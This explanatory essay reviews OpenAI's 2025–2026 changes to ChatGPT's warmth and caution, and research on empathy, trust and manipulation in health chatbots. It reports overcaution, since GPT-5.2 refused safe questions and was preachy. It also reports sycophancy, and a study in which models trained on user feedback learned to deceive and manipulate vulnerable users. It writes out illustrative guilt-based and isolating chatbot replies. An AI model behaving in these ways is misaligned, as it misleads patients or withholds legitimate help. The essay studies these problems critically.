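GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default on August 7, 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) described it as "less effusively agreeable". OpenAI had collected examples that would normally lead a model to agree too much and trained GPT-5 to respond differently. In a test built to provoke sycophancy, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6%. OpenAI acknowledged that such reductions can lower user satisfaction.

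OpenAI also meant GPT-5 to be less cautious in one respect, by making fewer unnecessary refusals. Earlier safety training had taught models either to comply or to refuse, but GPT-5 was trained to give the most helpful answer within safety limits. OpenAI reported that unnecessary refusals fell as a result. So if users found GPT-5 colder, more frequent refusals are unlikely to be the reason.

Many users found GPT-5 colder. The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). A week later, the company changed GPT-5's tone, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reported. In the announcement, quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*, OpenAI promised small touches such as "Good question"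 and "Great start", which add warmth but don't express empathy. It also said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

### Later changes of tone

OpenAI kept adjusting the balance. The table draws on OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, its announcements of individual models and, for May 2026, Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026).

| Date | Model | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
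| October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant | Better recognition of distress, with supportive language and referrals to crisis services |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | Warmer and more conversational by default |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, with a tone that adapts to the context |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer refusals, disclaimers and unrequested reassurances |
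| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | More personalised answers and fewer needless emoji |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Shorter, more direct answers that correct users when agreement wouldn't help |

The October update comes closest to training for caution. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced replies that fell short of the desired behaviour by 65% to 80%. That behaviour included recognising distress, responding with care and guiding people towards real-world support. Because the reported reduction combines all of these, it can't show whether expressed empathy rose along with referrals.

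OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025), published for the November release, shows old and new replies side by side. When a stressed user asked for relaxation tips, GPT-5 went straight to a list of techniques, while GPT-5.1 Instant first validated the stress as "totally normal, especially with everything you've got going on lately". GPT-5 did express sympathy in another example, where a user had spilled coffee before a meeting and feared looking like an idiot. It called this a "gut-punch feeling" and said it was sorry, while GPT-5.1 Thinking left out the apology and explained how embarrassment was distorting the user's judgement. OpenAI chose these examples, so they don't show how often either model wrote this way.

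In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI (2026) said that users' preference for GPT-4o's warmth had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated could be about 100,000 people. People who objected to the removal said that GPT-5.2 felt different partly because of added guardrails, which detect possible health concerns and discourage close relationships with the chatbot. Their explanation links caution to coldness, but it comes from the people most attached to GPT-4o.

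The March 2026 release fits that explanation less well. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) reported complaints that GPT-5.2 Instant refused safe questions and sounded overly cautious or preachy. It also said that GPT-5.2 made unwarranted assumptions about users' emotions. When asked "why can't i find love in san francisco", GPT-5.2 began with "you're not broken, and it's not just you". GPT-5.3 left that out but still said that such difficulties don't usually mean something is wrong with the person.

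GPT-5.2 had thus been both too cautious and too comforting, and OpenAI reduced both at the same time. If caution simply displaced emotional language, an overcautious model should have offered less comfort. However, the comfort in this example was a poor form of expressed empathy, because it responded to a feeling the user had not mentioned. Removing it would matter more if the model also stopped acknowledging feelings that patients do state, but the announcement doesn't address this.

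### Health answers in 2026

More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). The company reported that GPT-5.5 Instant was better than earlier models at explaining uncertainty, asking for missing information and recognising when someone may need urgent care.

More than 260 physicians help OpenAI assess such answers and have reviewed over 700,000 example replies. They consider whether a reply is accurate, clear, complete, useful and "appropriately cautious", and OpenAI turns their feedback into scoring criteria. In a separate comparison, physicians wrote answers with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's replies higher than the physicians' answers on every criterion, across 3,500 reviewed responses.

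These writers were under less time pressure than the Reddit volunteers in the study by Ayers and colleagues, so the comparison shows more about what physicians can do at their best. But none of the five criteria OpenAI named (accuracy, communication, completeness, instruction following and helpfulness for health decisions) scores empathy separately. "Communication" may include it, but a model could still improve on all five while acknowledging fewer fears. Training on such criteria could make replies colder, though OpenAI says it uses them to measure replies and doesn't say how far it also uses them as training rewards.

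The August update of GPT-5.6 Sol continued the emphasis on facts and directness. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that, on financial, medical and legal questions, replies with at least one factual error were about 68% less common than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and 62% less common for GPT-5.6 Luna, the version for free users. Shorter replies could seem less empathetic because readers tend to associate length with care, but a brief reply can still acknowledge a patient's fear in one sentence. OpenAI's main example of a more focused answer was about cycling to the beach, so it doesn't show whether the model does this.

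On October 7, 2026, OpenAI brought GPT-6 to ordinary chats, with GPT-6 Sol for subscribers and GPT-6 Luna for free users. The entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describes answers that combine text with diagrams and interactive tools, but does not mention warmth, hedging or emotional support. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had added a feature to ChatGPT's Health tab that lets people select a chart or medical record and receive a personalised explanation. A frightened patient who taps on an abnormal result may give the model no stated feeling to respond to, and a test based on empathic opportunities in messages would miss their distress too.

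### Has caution grown?

The answer depends on the kind of caution. OpenAI reports that its models now pay more attention to distress and explain uncertainty better in health answers, but refuse less often and add fewer needless caveats. Disclaimers were already uncommon in some models before the March 2026 release; Burns and colleagues counted few from GPT-4o.

A chatbot that gets better at detecting danger in its developer's own tests may still not be cautious enough in use. *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, describes an outside study of OpenAI's health product. In more than half of the scenarios that physicians considered emergencies, the system recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. Crisis alerts sometimes appeared in lower-risk cases but didn't appear in some higher-risk ones. The researchers tested the product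 at one point in time, so their results don't show a trend.

### Tone can change without preference training

Even a real change of tone between two versions of ChatGPT would not show what caused it, because OpenAI can noticeably change a model's tone through its system prompt, without retraining it. In April 2025, OpenAI used a new system prompt to reduce GPT-4o's sycophancy before it finished restoring the older model. In January 2026, it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by editing its system prompt.

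ChatGPT can also switch models during a conversation. From autumn 2025, it sent messages showing signs of acute distress to models that handled such messages better, so a frightened user and a calm one might have been answered by different models. When GPT-5 launched, the automatic switch broke for part of the day, and Altman said this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Some early complaints may therefore reflect a technical fault. Users can also choose a friendlier or more efficient style, and stored memories can make replies more personal.

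New models usually also differ from old ones in size, training data and several stages of training. OpenAI could give only an early assessment of its April 2025 update, which combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. Outsiders who compare GPT-4o with GPT-5 have far less information.

### Scripted conversations with three OpenAI models

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested the complaint that newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations, eight about mental health and six with a chatbot as a companion. In each, the user sent ten fixed messages, first disclosing a problem, then seeking advice, testing the relationship and reaching some resolution. GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini each replied to every conversation five times, producing 2,100 replies.

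A model judge scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities, taking the earlier messages into account. The definition of empathy included emotional attunement, validation and reflecting the user's emotional state, so the empathy score was close to a measure of expressed empathy. The table gives the averages.

| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
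| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
| Reliability | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 |
| Consistency | 9.70 | 9.66 | 9.66 |
| Boundaries between AI and user | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 |

The differences in empathy were not statistically significant overall. They were significant in the mental health conversations alone, but there the newer models scored slightly higher, at 8.92 and 8.91 compared with 8.80 for GPT-4o.

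Crisis detection improved much more clearly. In one conversation, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm was in acute distress. GPT-4o's average score fell to 3.6 at the second and third messages, and it failed to detect the crisis in two of five runs. GPT-5-mini's average never fell below 7.8. In another conversation, a lonely retiree became dependent on the chatbot. By the eighth message, GPT-4o's score had dropped from 10 to 4, while GPT-5-mini's was still 9.87.

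Advice safety fell because the newer models were more likely to give advice that, under the scoring rules, should come only from professionals. In the conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 and GPT-5-mini 7.64. When a manipulative user pressed for unsafe medical advice, GPT-4o scored 7.58, GPT-5-mini 6.46 and o4-mini 5.84.

These results complicate the idea that chatbots became colder by becoming more cautious. The model that users missed for its warmth also most reliably avoided taking on a professional's role. It consistently suggested talking to a doctor when asked whether to stop taking medication. Keeman and Keeman suggest that users may have experienced this restraint as care.

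#### How strong is the null result?

The lack of a significant difference doesn't rule out a real one. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads puts GPT-5-mini's empathy score between 0.13 points below and 0.33 points above GPT-4o's, with 95% confidence. The true range should be wider because the five runs of each conversation used the same script, but a large fall in empathy on this scale still looks unlikely.

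The bigger problem is the scale, on which all three models had a median of 9 out of 10, leaving little room to distinguish a good reply from an exceptional one. The system prompt also told every model to "be warm, helpful, and honest about your limitations". Keeman and Keeman describe the results as default behaviour, but a request for warmth could hide differences in how the models usually respond. A system prompt alone can raise a model's empathy score, as it did for Llama.

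The study did not test the models that most users were comparing. Its version of GPT-4o dated from August 2024, so it can't have included the later of the five major updates that OpenAI made to the personality and helpfulness of ChatGPT's GPT-4o between May 2024 and May 2025. The study also tested GPT-5-mini, a small model from August 2025 that ChatGPT used after people reached their limit for the full GPT-5. By the time of the protests in early 2026, most people were using GPT-5.2, which the study did not test.

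The judge model came from a company founded by one of the authors, and no human experts checked its scores. Other model judges have had difficulty distinguishing an empathetic reply from a less empathetic one of similar length and content. This judge did detect differences in crisis detection, but that doesn't show it could detect subtle changes in empathy. Bias towards the expected answer seems unlikely to explain the null result, since the authors had expected GPT-4o to score higher.

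Keeman and Keeman propose that users still noticed a loss because GPT-4o's replies varied more and people remembered its best moments. The evidence for this is thin. The standard deviation of empathy was 0.73 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for GPT-5-mini, and the paper does not report a significant difference in spread for empathy. The standard deviation was highest for o4-mini, at 0.81, yet that model had no comparable following. Keeman and Keeman attribute this to how few ordinary users talked to it. No users took part in the study, so it could not test either idea.

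### Drafts for patients in radiation oncology

A comparison of draft replies to real patients found a larger difference in empathy between systems. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, selected 51 messages that required clinical judgement, on matters such as side effects and medication. One set of drafts came from the tool built into Epic's widely used health record software. The other two came from the hospital's own system, which used one model to search the patient's records and then either GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the reply.

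Six clinicians rated the drafts without knowing which system had produced them. Overall quality averaged 2.95 out of 5 for Epic, 4.27 for GPT-4.1 and 4.39 for Gemini. The raters judged that about 70% of the drafts from the hospital's system needed no editing, compared with 28% of Epic's. The systems differed most in completeness and empathy, and less in correctness. Raters agreed more about empathy (weighted kappa = 0.61) than about correctness (0.25).

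Clinicians commented that some Epic drafts concentrated on acknowledgement, reassurance and supportive language but didn't directly answer the patient's question. Cao and colleagues suggest that this may be a conservative strategy to avoid unsupported recommendations. Clinicians, and perhaps patients, may find kind words hollow when the reply avoids the question, so Epic's drafts could have expressed plenty of empathy and still scored lower for perceived empathy. Miao and colleagues observed similar replies in *EmoRSS* that were sympathetic but gave no answer.

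Epic's drafts also became less complete as messages became harder, while the hospital's system was less affected. But fuller answers were not always correct. One Gemini draft mentioned medication that was not in the patient's chart, and another told a patient to fast before a blood test for prostate-specific antigen. The researchers did not count such errors systematically, so the study can't show which system was safest.

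It also cannot show that caution lowered Epic's empathy ratings. The hospital's system may have had more information about each patient, and its prompts placed fewer restrictions on the reply. Its developers had also chosen their models and prompts partly for empathy, using a pilot study in which two medical residents scored drafts for correctness, completeness, clarity and empathy. Epic's system did not go through this selection. A fair test of caution would give one model the same records and vary only the restrictions in its prompt.

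## When does warmth mislead or manipulate patients?

Kind wording can mislead a patient without manipulating him. If a chatbot gently tells the man with the fluttering heart that he can skip the heart tracing, he may believe the advice because it sounded caring, although the mistake comes from the chatbot's poor medical knowledge. Manipulation is narrower because it covers only influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement.

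### Support, persuasion and manipulation

Philosophers disagree about the details, but most accounts described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of coercion. In one example of pressure, a patient doubts that he should take a drug but agrees only to keep the goodwill of his doctor, who will be upset if he refuses. The drug is necessary, and the doctor has told no lies.

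Appealing to emotion is not manipulative in itself. Graphic warnings about smoking may teach people nothing new, but the fear they cause fits the danger. On one version of the trickery account, a reply manipulates a patient if it tries to make the patient more frightened or guilty than the facts warrant.

Suppose the man writes, "I don't want the heart tracing. I'm scared of what they'll find." Three replies could urge him to have it:

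- Support: "After what happened to your father, it makes sense that you dread the result. I'd still have the tracing. Could someone go with you?"
- Open persuasion: "I recommend the tracing. It takes a few minutes, doesn't hurt and can pick up rhythm problems that doctors can treat. Your father's early death is another reason to check, because some heart conditions run in families."
- Manipulation: "I couldn't bear to lose you the way you lost your father. If you care about the people who love you, you'll book it today."

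All three replies recommend the same sensible test and mention the same death. The supportive reply responds to his fear and offers a way to make the test easier. The persuasive one gives him reasons he can question or check. The manipulative one uses guilt and a claim of personal attachment, and tells him nothing about the test or his own risk. It is also the most emotional, so a classifier that scores emotional intensity might rate it highest.

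Many definitions of manipulation also require intent. It is unclear whether a chatbot has intentions in the relevant sense, but its wording can exploit a patient's fear whether or not it does.

### Trust in wrong advice

People often trust inaccurate medical answers even when the answers are not especially warm. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) collected patients' questions and doctors' replies from the website HealthTap and had GPT-3, now a very old model, answer the same questions. Four physicians checked GPT-3's answers. An answer counted as low-accuracy if most verdicts were "maybe" or worse, so some were doubtful rather than plainly wrong.

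In one experiment, 96 members of the public each judged ten replies without knowing who or what had written them. The table shows the share of replies they considered valid and the replies' average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Judgement | Doctors | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
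| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Readers trusted the low-accuracy answers about as much as the doctors' replies. The study varied the source and accuracy of the replies, not their warmth, and a sentiment program found no significant difference in sentiment between the three groups. Readers found GPT-3's answers easier to understand, so clear writing may have been enough to win their trust.

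Other experiments varied empathy itself. Ouyang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses*, showed people pictures of consultations with a medical chatbot. Empathic wording increased their trust in the chatbot and their intention to use it. Seitz (2024), in *Artificial empathy in healthcare chatbots*, compared a chatbot that showed no empathy with versions that claimed to share the patient's feelings, expressed sympathy or offered practical help. All the empathic versions seemed warmer, and warmth was linked to greater trust. But shared feelings and sympathy also made the chatbot seem less authentic, which offset part of the gain in trust.

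These experiments measured trust but didn't test whether people could reject bad advice. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, came closer to testing this, but with trivia instead of medicine. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly. Some people had a neutral chatbot and others had a warm one. The warm chatbot gave the same answers but added emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" Everyone could check the answers online.

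When the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with it (a coefficient of 0.72 on the log-odds scale, p = 0.030), though the estimate is compatible with anything from almost no effect to a fourfold increase. Warmth did not significantly reduce the number of correct answers, perhaps because people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer sometimes chose another wrong one.

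Warmth had almost the same effect when the chatbot was right (0.66, p = 0.057), and the effect was not significant across all questions combined. If the effect is real, warmth seems to make people more inclined to agree in general, without helping them tell good answers from bad.

By contrast, a larger experiment by the same researchers, *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), found that warmth sometimes made an assistant less persuasive. The 407 participants read experts' advice on a fictional city's flood-protection budget, then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts. The assistant lowered their confidence in the experts most when it was neutral and made no personal references. Adding greetings, praise and emojis to this version weakened its effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. Warmth did not weaken the effect when the assistant also linked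 its arguments to the person's job or hobbies.

Across the versions, 54% to 60% of the people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation, and warmth made no detectable difference. Praise and emojis may suit trivia better than a serious decision about flooding. Neither experiment used expressed empathy, so a sentence about the death of the man's father could have a different effect.

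In *Empathy Cuts Both Ways in Clinical AI*, Sorin and Klang (2026) argue that empathy may make people more likely to accept advice, whether it is right or wrong. They acknowledge that existing studies do not prove this for clinical advice. Empathy might also increase trust by helping people understand an explanation, which should make them better at rejecting mistakes. The trivia results seem to fit general persuasion better than improved understanding, but they are too uncertain to be conclusive.

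Some framings may make people more careful. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), community health workers in India judged advice from several chatbots. In clear-cut cases, they trusted 90.5% of the correct advice from a chatbot presented as the voice of the health department and followed only 9.1% of its incorrect advice. The researchers think the chatbot's authoritative tone interrupted the workers' routine and made them reflect. The study varied the social framing of the advice, not its warmth, and trained health workers may spot errors that patients would miss.

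### Reassurance that delays care

False reassurance is especially dangerous because it is what a patient hopes to hear. "You've been through so much, and I'm sure your heart is fine" expresses empathy, but it could persuade him to cancel his appointment.

No experiment described here measured whether warm reassurance delayed care. The nearest evidence is about whether people recognise bad advice. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 short exchanges with a medical chatbot, five of which contained inaccurate advice. The share who thought the inaccurate advice was accurate ranged from 11% for heartburn to 36% for a headache with disturbed vision. For chest pain, 27% thought it was accurate and another 31% were neutral.

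In Denecke and Gabarron's study, the chatbot's tone varied between confident and tentative, not between warm and cold. Tone made little difference, and people generally found the chatbot confident however it phrased its advice. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people would seek a second opinion. Hedging may therefore protect patients less than developers hope. The evidence is only suggestive, because each exchange combined accuracy, tone and disclaimers differently, and the researchers classified the advice themselves without having a clinician check it.

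Whether an AI system agrees with people may influence them more than its manner does. *What's the Difference?* (2026) compared humanlike and machine-like voices in a system that responded to people's own diagnoses. People became more confident when the system confirmed their diagnosis, which could entrench a wrong one. They often changed their minds when it contradicted them, even though their original diagnosis could be correct. These effects came from what the system said rather than how human it sounded.

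Wrong advice can also send people to a doctor unnecessarily. In the HealthTap study, people were slightly more inclined to seek medical attention after low-accuracy answers than after doctors' replies (3.66 compared with 3.42), though the difference was not significant. An evaluation that measured only delayed care would miss unnecessary visits.

### Attachment and seeking human help

A warm chatbot might also keep patients from turning to other people. For example, it could tell the man with the flutter, "You don't need to worry your sister with this, I'm always here." Asking "Could your sister go with you?" would be just as friendly and would encourage him to seek her support.

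*How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes* tested a milder form of this. Fifty-two people chatted with a friendly AI for five consecutive days and, in the comparison condition, wrote a journal. They rated technology's capacity for empathy at 67.8 after the chats and 51.6 after journaling, a standardized difference of 0.74. Their trust in chatbots barely differed (3.30 after the chats and 3.25 after journaling).

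People can come to feel better understood by chatbots without trusting them more. The experiment compared a friendly AI with no AI, so any kind of conversation could have made people feel better understood. It also did not measure whether anyone became less willing to consult a friend or a doctor. The lonely retiree in Keeman and Keeman's study followed a script, so his dependence on the chatbot is not evidence of how warmth affects real users.

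### Training on users' approval

When developers train a model on users' approval, they reward whatever users like, including comforting falsehoods. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train models to earn positive feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned extreme tactics, including manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

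This fits the mathematics of preference training, in which the reward depends on both the user's message and the reply. If a message reveals that someone is easily swayed, a model can earn more approval by manipulating that person without losing any from other users. Testing may not reveal the problem, because a developer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

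The experiment varied the source of reward rather than warmth, and its users were not real patients. OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o was a related failure outside the laboratory, but it is not evidence that the model singled out vulnerable users.

Users may notice flattery when it is obvious. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun (2025) had 224 people use a chatbot that was either complimentary or neutral, and that either adapted its opinion to theirs or kept its own. Adapting its opinion made people trust the complimentary chatbot less and the neutral one more. Quiet agreement may therefore mislead people more than effusive praise does. Making a medical chatbot less effusive without also reducing its tendency to agree could make the problem harder to see.

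People can still trust an adviser they consider sycophantic. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person, or had no discussion. Participants judged the chatbots to be more sycophantic than human advisers, but also more rational, trustworthy and convincing. Donations did not differ between the three conditions. The study varied whether the adviser was an AI, not how warm it was, so it cannot show what warmth contributed.

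### Persuasion may depend more on facts than on kindness

AI systems can be very persuasive without any special warmth. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt (2026) compared AI systems with laypeople, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and champion debaters, in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts had chosen their topics, prepared in advance and could earn £1,000 bonuses.

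The AI's persuasive advantage over experts seemed to come from supplying more information, faster. After coaching, experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes earlier experiments that also identified factual richness as a main source of AI persuasion.

These studies compared AI with humans and did not isolate warmth or test medical advice. Still, they suggest that a chatbot stripped of kind words would keep much of its persuasive power. A cold reply with ten confident claims, two of them false, might mislead the man with the flutter more than a kind reply with only one claim. Supplying accurate, relevant facts is an open way to persuade, but a long list can overwhelm someone who can't check it.

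### Is a machine's empathy deceptive?

Another objection to warmth applies even when the advice is correct. When a person says "I'm so sorry", the listener normally assumes the speaker feels something. If a model feels nothing, the same words create a false impression, and a frightened patient may take comfort in concern that does not exist.

According to San Francisco State University's *In New Paper, Faculty Members Argue AI Is No Substitute for Empathy* (2021), Carlos Montemayor, Jodi Halpern and Abrol Fairweather hold that simulating empathy with AI is impossible, because AI cannot experience emotion, and immoral, because patients in distress deserve human empathy. Perry (2023), in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, argues that people show someone matters to them by spending limited time and effort on empathising with that person. An AI gives up neither when it responds,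 so its response doesn't show that the person matters to it.

*The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”* argues that recognition, in which two parties acknowledge each other as persons, is more basic to a clinical encounter than empathy. On this view, a chatbot could use exactly the right words and still fail to give patients the recognition they are entitled to expect.

One reply is that patients may benefit from feeling understood, whether or not the AI feels anything. *In praise of empathic AI* sets aside whether AI can truly empathise and focuses on when its expressions of empathy help or harm the people who receive them. That focus is reasonable for a patient who is frightened at night and has no doctor to talk to. But a benefit does not by itself excuse deception, and the trials that found small benefits from empathic consultations involved human clinicians, not AI.

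Clinicians also use learned phrases, which they practise in training and repeat when they are tired. If such phrases are acceptable without a matching emotion, empathetic words don't need feeling to be honest. The comparison has limits, though, because a tired doctor can still worry about a patient and remains responsible for what happens next.

The most practical reply is to avoid claiming to feel emotions. Instead of "I'm heartbroken for you", which describes the speaker's emotion, a system can write "After losing your father that way, of course a flutter in your chest frightens you", which describes only the patient's situation and is true whoever writes it. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* similarly argues that a system can acknowledge distress without posing as a clinician who feels it, as long as patients can still identify a responsible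 professional when advice needs clinical judgement.

Patients may prefer such wording too. Besides Seitz's results, Kim found in an online experiment that a health chatbot's claims to share emotions made it seem less authentic, which lowered people's intention to follow its advice. Even a carefully worded draft from a model could still give a patient false comfort if it is sent under a doctor's name, because people find the same words more empathetic when they believe a human wrote them.

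This wording addresses the objection about deception but not the others. A truthful acknowledgement still requires no effort or sacrifice from the machine, and it does not provide mutual recognition. Those objections apply mainly to replacing clinicians, and their strength depends on the task. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) identifies psychotherapy and long-term treatment of chronic illness as settings where patients are thought to need to feel truly cared for. Someone asking how to prepare for an electrocardiogram may need much less.

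### When a flat reply leaves distress unanswered

Avoiding warmth also has risks. If the man mentions his father and receives only a list of causes, he may decide that his fears are unwelcome and never add that he nearly fainted on the stairs. Even an accurate model would then base its next reply on incomplete information.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Health Inquiry with AI*, examined whether a chatbot's empathy changed what 48 people in mainland China wrote to it. Each person imagined having several health problems and discussed them with a chatbot that expressed empathy in words, in images, in both or in neither. Their messages were about five or six Chinese characters longer after empathetic wording, but did not contain significantly more questions, concerns or volunteered information. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the extra text may have been politeness.

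The topic mattered more. People asked the most questions about embarrassing symptoms and expressed the most concern about mental health. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that flat replies discourage patients from speaking up, but it could easily have missed the effect because the sample was small and people who are only imagining an illness have no real secret to withhold.

Patients may also dismiss correct information because of how it sounds. *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026), an Australian survey, found that people perceived one of two health summaries as much more empathetic than the other, mainly because of its tone and word choice rather than its clinical content. Its researchers warn that even an accurate summary may seem cold or alienating, but they also say developers should not use empathy to hide inaccuracy.

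If warmth makes people more likely to accept any advice, its value depends on how good the advice is. Suppose kind wording led 50 more patients in every thousand to follow a chatbot's advice, and the chatbot was right nine times out of ten. About 45 of those 50 would follow good advice and five would follow bad advice. That may be a good trade-off for questions about sleep or diet, but it is a poor one if the five have chest pain and the chatbot has told them to wait until morning.

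## How should warmth be specified and tested?

Kind wording helps patients only when the advice is good, so a developer needs to ask for kindness and good advice separately. An instruction to "be warm" doesn't separate them, and judges may interpret it differently. One may look for acknowledgment of the patient's fear, another for a friendly tone or a comforting promise, and their choices all go into the same training data.

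### What developers ask for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's announcement of an earlier version summed up the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful", without specifying any behaviour. The passage on warmth in the October 27, 2025 version still mostly describes qualities, such as "frank, genuine friendliness", but its examples are more precise.

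In one example, a user is grieving for a father who died last year and thinks friends are tired of hearing about it. The approved and rejected replies both open with condolences. The approved reply then says it is natural to still be thinking about him, but the rejected one tells the user to either keep dwelling on it or move forward. A program that counted sympathetic phrases could score the two openings equally.

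OpenAI's rules for mental health conversations are easier to check. Models should acknowledge the user's feelings and show understanding without judgement. They should not offer unrealistic reassurance or pretend to know what the user is going through. One rejected reply to a suicidal user begins "I am not a therapist, but I encourage you to find one", which refers the user elsewhere without acknowledging their feelings. OpenAI therefore treats this typical form of cautious neutrality as a mistake, at least in a crisis.

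For medical questions, OpenAI asks for replies that give information without definitive advice, plus a short disclaimer or referral. In its example, a user asks why they get dizzy and can't see after standing up quickly. The approved reply explains a typical cause, suggests standing up slowly and lists reasons to consult a doctor. The rejected reply is a one-sentence diagnosis. Neither acknowledges that losing one's sight might be frightening. That may be fine here, since the user mentions no fear, but a judge who learned from these examples might reward acknowledgement in mental health conversations and only hedging and referral for physical symptoms, even though some patients with physical symptoms, like the man with the fluttering heart, need acknowledgement too.

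OpenAI also ranks these rules by who can override them, and the rule on medical advice is two levels above the guideline on warmth. A model that treated the two as conflicting would therefore choose caution over warmth.

OpenAI ranks answers by correctness and hedging, from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. It also tells models to avoid excessive hedging and disclaimers. The ranking is precise, but only a judge who knows the right answer can apply it. A rater without medical training can see that a reply hedges but can't judge whether it should.

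The rule on flattery is easy to test. The facts in a reply should stay the same however the user phrases the question, so a tester can ask about coughing and heart attacks twice, once neutrally and once while stating a firm belief. The rules also forbid white lies, such as answering "I'm sure she'll forgive you" when a user who cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will.

OpenAI revised the document in December 2025, mainly to add principles for teenagers. It revised it again in August 2026 to clarify how models should handle false premises and to add a section on being clear about their capabilities and limits. The document describes intended behaviour, so it is not evidence of how ChatGPT behaves. Some of its rules also have no matching safety test. In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal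 mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests, but neither test would show that a model had stopped acknowledging fear in replies about palpitations.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on explaining reasons than on listing rules. It also forbids white lies, and it counts needless caveats and vague, overcautious answers as failures. In one example, someone whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently. Instead of claiming that nothing could have been done, Claude can point out that things are clearer in hindsight than they were at the time, and that the person's grief shows how much they cared. A coder could check whether both statements are true and whether they respond to what the person wrote. The wider aim of framing things with compassion leaves more to the judge's discretion.

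### What clinicians learn to do

Frameworks for teaching clinicians tend to describe actions, because a teacher has to watch a student and say what was missing. NURSE is a set of five ways to respond to emotion: naming, understanding, respecting, supporting and exploring. Applied to the man with the flutter, they might produce:

- Naming: "It sounds as though this frightens you."
- Understanding: "After your father's death, that makes sense."
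- Respecting: "Noting when it started was a sensible thing to do."
- Supporting: "I can help you prepare for the appointment."
- Exploring: "What worries you most about it?"

SPIKES is a six-step protocol for breaking bad news. The clinician prepares the setting, asks what the patient already understands (perception), asks how much they want to know (invitation), gives the information in small pieces (knowledge), responds to emotions, and agrees on a plan (strategy and summary). The Calgary-Cambridge guide covers a whole consultation and breaks it into dozens of skills, including openly acknowledging the patient's views and feelings.

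These frameworks contain vague terms as well. The table gives an example of each kind of instruction.

| Specification | Behaviour that a coder can check | Quality that needs more judgement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's specification | Acknowledge feelings in mental health conversations | Genuine friendliness |
| Anthropic's constitution | Tell no white lies | Compassionate framing |
| NURSE | Name the emotion | Respect |
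| SPIKES | Ask what the patient already understands | Not being too blunt |
| Calgary-Cambridge | Give information in pieces and check understanding | Respect and interest |

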